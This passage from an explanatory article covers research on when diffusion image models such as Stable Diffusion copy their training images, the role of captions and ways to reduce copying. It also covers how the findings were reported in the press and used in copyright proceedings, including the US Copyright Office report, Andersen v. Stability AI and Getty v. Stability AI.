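*Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also gives a theoretical reason why a model can copy some images while inventing others. It analyses a simplified two-layer network trained on well-separated groups of images, and proves that training has a possible end state in which the network stores duplicated images whole but learns general patterns from groups with many different examples. The proof does not show that training always reaches that state.

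### Images without duplicates

Researchers disagree about which images a model memorizes when there are no duplicates. Merger and Goldt trained models on CIFAR-10 and Celeb-A and found that isolated images, those with few similar neighbours, were the most likely to be memorized. The same model could copy training images in sparse regions of the data while generating new images in dense regions. As the training set grew, copying faded first in the dense regions.

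Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found that images made of common features were memorized first. They started with artificial strings of symbols, which let them calculate exactly how common each example was, and then used Celeb-A portraits labelled with attributes such as "bald". Portraits with common combinations of attributes appeared in the output earlier in training than portraits with unusual combinations. Every training example was unique, so a model may still copy after duplicates are removed.

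The two results are less contradictory than they seem. Merger and Goldt measured isolation by comparing pixels, and a portrait with ordinary attributes can still have unusual pixels because of its pose or background. They also measured how often generated images were copies of their nearest training image, whereas Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues measured when each training image first appeared. An unusual image could be copied closely whenever the model generates something like it, yet appear late because the model rarely generates anything like it.

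In the follow-up, Somepalli and colleagues also found that models copied images with simple structure more often than complex ones. The correlation between an image's complexity and its similarity score was about -0.3. Some of this correlation may be measurement error, because SSCD produces false matches on simple textures.

### Captions

The follow-up tested the role of captions by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 2.1, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. The researchers used Imagenette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet, and gave its images four kinds of captions:

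- the same caption for every image, "An image"
- the name of the category
- a description written by BLIP, a captioning model
- six random word fragments, different for each image.

Somepalli and colleagues measured copying by the similarity score that the top 5% of generated images exceeded. Copying was lowest with the identical captions, higher with random captions and highest with the BLIP descriptions. A caption can therefore help a model retrieve an image even if it doesn't describe that image, though a relevant description works better. They compare specific captions to keys that unlock particular images in the model's memory. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) cites a related result by Gu and colleagues, who identified small datasets and uninformative conditioning as critical factors in memorization.

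The researchers generated the test images from the training captions, so the experiment measures how well a caption retrieves its own image. It does not measure how often a new prompt would lead to copying.

Somepalli and colleagues also looked for the same effect in Stable Diffusion. They searched 8 million LAION images and found about 50 groups of near-duplicates with at least 250 images each. When they used captions from these groups as prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 copied some of the images, but only from groups whose captions were also similar. Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose developers had removed duplicates before training, copied almost none of them. This evidence is more direct than that from the fine-tuning experiments, but it covers only the most heavily duplicated images in one part of LAION.

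López Amado and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.4 can sometimes restore part of a training image without its caption. They tested 94 images that the model was known to reproduce in whole or in part. For some of these, the model retained the image more strongly with no caption than with a wrong one, and it could fill in a covered quarter of the image without a caption. The follow-up's comparison of captions to keys fits most of the evidence, but a model can also memorize an image independently of its caption.

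### Ways to reduce copying

If specific captions help a model retrieve images, varying the captions should make copying less likely. Somepalli and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 10,000 LAION images. In some versions, they made selected images five times as likely to appear in training, either with the same caption each time or with different ones. They also compared ways of changing the text. The table shows the score that the top 5% of generated images exceeded. A lower score means less copying.

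| Change to the text | No duplicates | Duplicates with varied captions | Duplicates with the same caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.638 | 0.576 | 0.663 |
| 20 extra captions for every image during training | 0.420 | 0.470 | 0.470 |
| Random words added or replaced in the prompt | 0.524 | 0.489 | 0.555 |

Extra captions worked best, reducing the score from 0.663 to 0.470 for a training set with duplicated images and captions. The top 5% of images scored above 0.663 before the change and above 0.470 after it. With a cut-off of 0.5, the share of likely copies therefore fell from more than 5% to less than 5%. The 29% drop in the score does not measure how much copying fell.

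Duplicates with the same caption raised the score only slightly, from 0.638 to 0.663, while duplicates with varied captions lowered it to 0.576. In this experiment, captions mattered more than duplication. This may differ when a model is trained from scratch on billions of images. Here, fine-tuning used each image about 160 times even without added duplicates, so extra copies could make less difference.

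Varying captions is practical because developers can keep near-duplicates in the training set and rewrite only their captions. Changing the prompt is less effective, but it works on models that are already trained. The researchers report that neither approach much reduced image quality or how well images matched their prompts.

Later methods work during image generation. Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (*You Don't Need All That Attention*, 2026) steer each step of noise removal away from the memorized training image and towards a different image that still fits the prompt. They report that this reduced both exact copies and template copies, in which only part of the image changes, more consistently than earlier methods across two model designs.

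## How the paper was received and used

Press coverage of the paper began in December 2022, the month its authors posted it. TechCrunch's *Image-generating AI can copy and paste from training data, raising IP concerns* quoted an unnamed researcher who said it was "virtually impossible to verify" that an image from Stable Diffusion was new and not "stolen from the training set". The researcher added that artists "should absolutely be alarmed" that others might be profiting from their work without consent.

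The person TechCrunch quoted was one of the paper's authors. TechCrunch reported that the authors had submitted the paper to a conference that banned media interviews before acceptance, and that one of them had answered by email on condition of anonymity. A copy of the story on the website of TRAILS, an AI institute at the University of Maryland, attributes the quotes to "a researcher in the field", which makes them sound like independent confirmation. But even in that copy, the researcher describes the findings with the words "we show".

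The claim about verification is literally true, because a search that finds no copies does not prove that none exist, especially when it covers less than 0.6% of the training data. But the quote leaves out how common copies are. "Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?" concludes, in a passage quoted at length by the AI news site The Decoder, that typical images from large models do not appear to contain detectable copied content, but that copies occur "often enough that their presence cannot be safely ignored".

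The word "stolen" also goes further than the paper. Somepalli and colleagues wrote that copying might be acceptable, desirable or fair use in some situations and "stealing" in others, but did not say where the boundary lies. (Fair use is the US doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission.) Their 1.88% figure measures resemblance and does not show who owned the matched images or whether anyone profited from the copies.

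### Errors in the coverage

TechCrunch got the method wrong. According to the story, the researchers generated images from LAION captions, wrote new captions to make Stable Diffusion replicate those images, and then compared the two generated sets. In fact, the researchers used only one round of captions in the main test and compared the results with training images. The story's picture caption also wrongly describes the bottom row as images the researchers had prompted. They are real images from LAION. The mistake matters because a resemblance between two generated images would not show that either was copied from the training data. TechCrunch may have confused the main test with the separate experiments on handwritten prompts.

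The story also says that Stable Diffusion copied 1.88% of the time "across all their experiments", although the figure comes only from the 9,000 LAION captions. It then mentions an estimate that Stable Diffusion had already made over 170 million images. Multiplying the two gives about 3.2 million copies, but this result means little because users do not usually copy their prompts from training captions.

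TechCrunch reported that the ImageNet model showed no significant copying and that the researchers advised against reading too much into their findings. It also reported that they suggested differentially private training as a remedy. This limits how much a model can learn from any single image, but usually reduces quality somewhat. All three points are in the second half of the story, which the TRAILS copy leaves out.

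The Decoder described the main test correctly and explained that the search covered only a small part of the training data, but its closing summary is stronger than the passage it quotes. The Decoder wrote that copying happens often enough that its existence "cannot be denied", whereas the authors wrote that it could not safely be ignored.

*Image Generators Copy Training Data*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, gave the most detailed account of the detector, including why comparing whole images can miss a small copied area. But it wrongly says that the researchers also split the feature vectors into chunks for the Stable Diffusion test, where they compared whole SSCD vectors. It also suggests that literal copying of an artwork would seem to violate copyright, a legal conclusion that the paper avoids.

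### Use by researchers

In 2023 Somepalli and colleagues presented a shorter version at the Workshop on Generative AI and Law in Honolulu, where the organisers selected it as a spotlight poster. The two-page text covers only the Stable Diffusion results, and its title ends "in Stable Diffusion" instead of "in Diffusion Models". They added no legal analysis and left out the ImageNet result and the experiments on dataset size, so a lawyer who read only this version would not learn that some models showed little or no copying.

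Later researchers have used SSCD similarity more than split-product, the score the authors devised. Later studies use different cut-offs, so their copying rates are not directly comparable.

The authors' 2023 follow-up measured copying by the 95th percentile of similarity scores, the score that the top 5% of images exceed. This avoids choosing a cut-off but can miss rare copying. Suppose 3% of a model's images are near-exact copies that score 0.95 and all the others score 0.2. The 95th percentile is then 0.2, the same as for a model that never copies. The 170 close matches in the 2022 study would barely have affected this measure, because they made up less than 5% of the images. The measure works better for small fine-tuned models, which copy more often.

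### Similar images, stored copies and infringement

In copyright disputes, this kind of evidence is relevant to whether a model's output resembles a training image, whether the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) contain a copy of that image, and whether anyone has broken the law. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

A similarity score cannot settle questions of ownership, originality or fair use. A close copy of Hokusai's *Great Wave*, for example, suggests that the model has retained something of the picture, but it infringes no copyright in the print, which is nearly 200 years old. Conversely, a company might infringe copyright by downloading protected pictures for training, even if its model never generates anything like them.

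SSCD can also miss resemblances that matter legally. Copyright can protect a cartoon character as well as individual drawings of it, so a generated picture of Snoopy in a new pose might infringe without closely matching any one training image. The legal scholar Matthew Sag calls this the "Snoopy problem".

EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued from file size that Stable Diffusion could not contain its whole training set. The model takes up about 4 gigabytes, and EFF put the number of training images at more than 5 billion:

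$$\frac{4\ \text{billion bytes}}{5\ \text{billion images}} = 0.8\ \text{bytes per image}$$

Even a tiny image file takes thousands of bytes. Using the figure of 2 billion images for version 1.4 raises the average to only 2 bytes per image, so the argument still holds.

But an average does not show how a model divides its capacity, and a model too small to contain every image could still contain some. For example, 1,000 images stored at 50,000 bytes each would take up 50 million bytes, just over 1% of a 4-gigabyte file, and the rest could hold general patterns learned from the other images. This is only an illustration, since networks do not store pictures as separate files. The experiments on duplicated images also suggest that models retain some images much more firmly than others.

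EFF accepted that a model might retain a few heavily duplicated images, but put the chance of reproducing a training image, even with a prompt designed to do so, at less than one in a million. It concluded that at most a handful of copyright holders might have a claim. The one-in-a-million figure probably comes from *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who extracted 109 images after generating 175 million, or about 0.6 per million. But that ratio understates the chance that a well-chosen prompt will work. Carlini and colleagues counted a caption only if at least 10 of its 500 pictures were nearly the same, so a successful caption produced near-copies at least 2% of the time. They also ignored the partial copies that the 2022 study counted.

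### The US Copyright Office report

The U.S. Copyright Office cites the 2022 paper in a footnote to *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, released in May 2025 as a pre-publication version. The footnote also cites Carlini and colleagues, among others, to support the statement that researchers have done considerable work on how much models memorize and why. The discussion there does not describe the study or mention the 1.88% figure.

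The Office recorded a dispute among the companies and organisations that sent it comments. Google said a model contains no copy of its training data. OpenAI accepted that some memorization can happen but called it "a bug, not a feature". The advocacy group Public Knowledge made much the same argument as EFF, comparing the 4-gigabyte model with about 80,000 gigabytes of training images.

The Office concluded that whether copying a model's weights also copies its training images depends on the model and the work. If a model can generate a substantially similar copy of a training image, and the prompt did not supply the image's creative content, that content must exist in the weights in some form. Weights can store an image as numbers that nobody can recognize by looking at them, just as a JPEG file does. The Office therefore saw "a strong argument" that copying the weights legally counts as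 copying the works the model has memorized, but only those works, and fair use could still excuse the copying.

This reasoning makes studies of copied output relevant to the legal status of the model itself. The strongest evidence would be a near-exact match that a person had checked. An SSCD score just above 0.5 would be much weaker evidence, because the two images might share only a texture or layout.

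### Andersen v. Stability AI

Artists including Sarah Andersen and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in California in January 2023, and later added Runway, which had helped develop Stable Diffusion. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2023) discusses research on memorization in detail, relying mainly on Carlini and colleagues and on Webster, who had also found copies in the output of Midjourney 4. That discussion does not cite the 2022 paper.

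This omission is surprising because the artists needed evidence of partial copying. They objected that Carlini and colleagues had counted only nearly identical images, and alleged that they would have found many more under a looser standard, closer to the legal test of substantial similarity. The 2022 study had already used a looser standard, though it was based on a similarity score rather than a legal test.

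The complaint also goes beyond the research it cites. It alleges that a trained diffusion model can reconstruct copies of "each training image", but Carlini and colleagues recovered only 109 images from Stable Diffusion. It also argues that newer models are likely to memorize more because they are larger, whereas Webster found far fewer exact copies in Stable Diffusion 2, whose developers had removed duplicate training images.

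Another study in the complaint, by Stephen Casper and colleagues, concerns style. They asked Stable Diffusion 1.5 for artwork by 70 named artists, and CLIP matched 81% of the results to the right artist. This is good evidence of imitation, but it does not show that the model copied any particular picture.

The artists also quoted Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, who had described Stable Diffusion as 100,000 gigabytes of images compressed into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate" any of them. EFF cited the same difference in size as evidence that the model could not contain all the images. On that point EFF's argument is much stronger, because a promotional remark is not evidence that that much compression is possible.

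In August 2024, Judge William Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the artists' main copyright claims go ahead (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss*, 2024). The order's passages on memorization research refer to "articles by academics and others" and do not name the 2022 paper. At that stage, Orrick had to assume that the artists' factual allegations were true and decide only whether their claims were plausible, and the articles helped make them plausible. He left open whether copying was a glitch, as Stability AI argued, or part of the design.

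Runway asked Judge Orrick to consider the full text of three of the academic articles, but he refused to use them to settle factual disputes so early in the case. He also dismissed claims that the companies had removed copyright information, such as signatures, from the artists' work. In his view, those claims required identical copies, and the artists had not alleged that any output was identical to one of their works.

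The artists filed another amended complaint in October 2024, according to The Fashion Law's *Andersen, et al., v. Stability AI Ltd., et al*. The court has still not decided whether the companies infringed copyright. In September 2026, Judge Orrick moved the summary judgment hearing, where he can test the evidence for the claims, to 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026).

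### Getty Images v. Stability AI

In November 2025, the UK High Court ruled on the narrower question of whether Stability AI had brought an "infringing copy" into the UK by distributing Stable Diffusion there. This was the main copyright question left after Getty Images, a photo agency, dropped its claims about the model's training and some of its output. SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* explains that Getty dropped the training claim because it could not show a sufficient link to the UK, and the output claim after Stability AI blocked the prompts in question.

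The judge, Joanna Smith, decided that it had not. In the passage that the law firm Wiggin (2025) quotes, she wrote that training on Getty's photographs had changed the weights, but that "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works". The passage does not mention the 2022 paper or its measurements.

The ruling is compatible with the evidence that Stable Diffusion can copy some images. It concerned Getty's photographs, and the court found on the evidence that the weights had never stored infringing copies of those works (Adde 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). But the judge also described the weights as purely the product of learned patterns and features, which is harder to reconcile with the US Copyright Office's view that a pattern can be specific enough to amount to a copy. TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI* agrees with the judge but identifies memorization as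 critics' main objection.

A week after the London judgment, a Munich court took a different approach to memorization in another AI case. Bristows' *The judgment in Getty Images v Stability AI* presents this as a sign of how far judges differ. Getty appealed against the London ruling, and the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.
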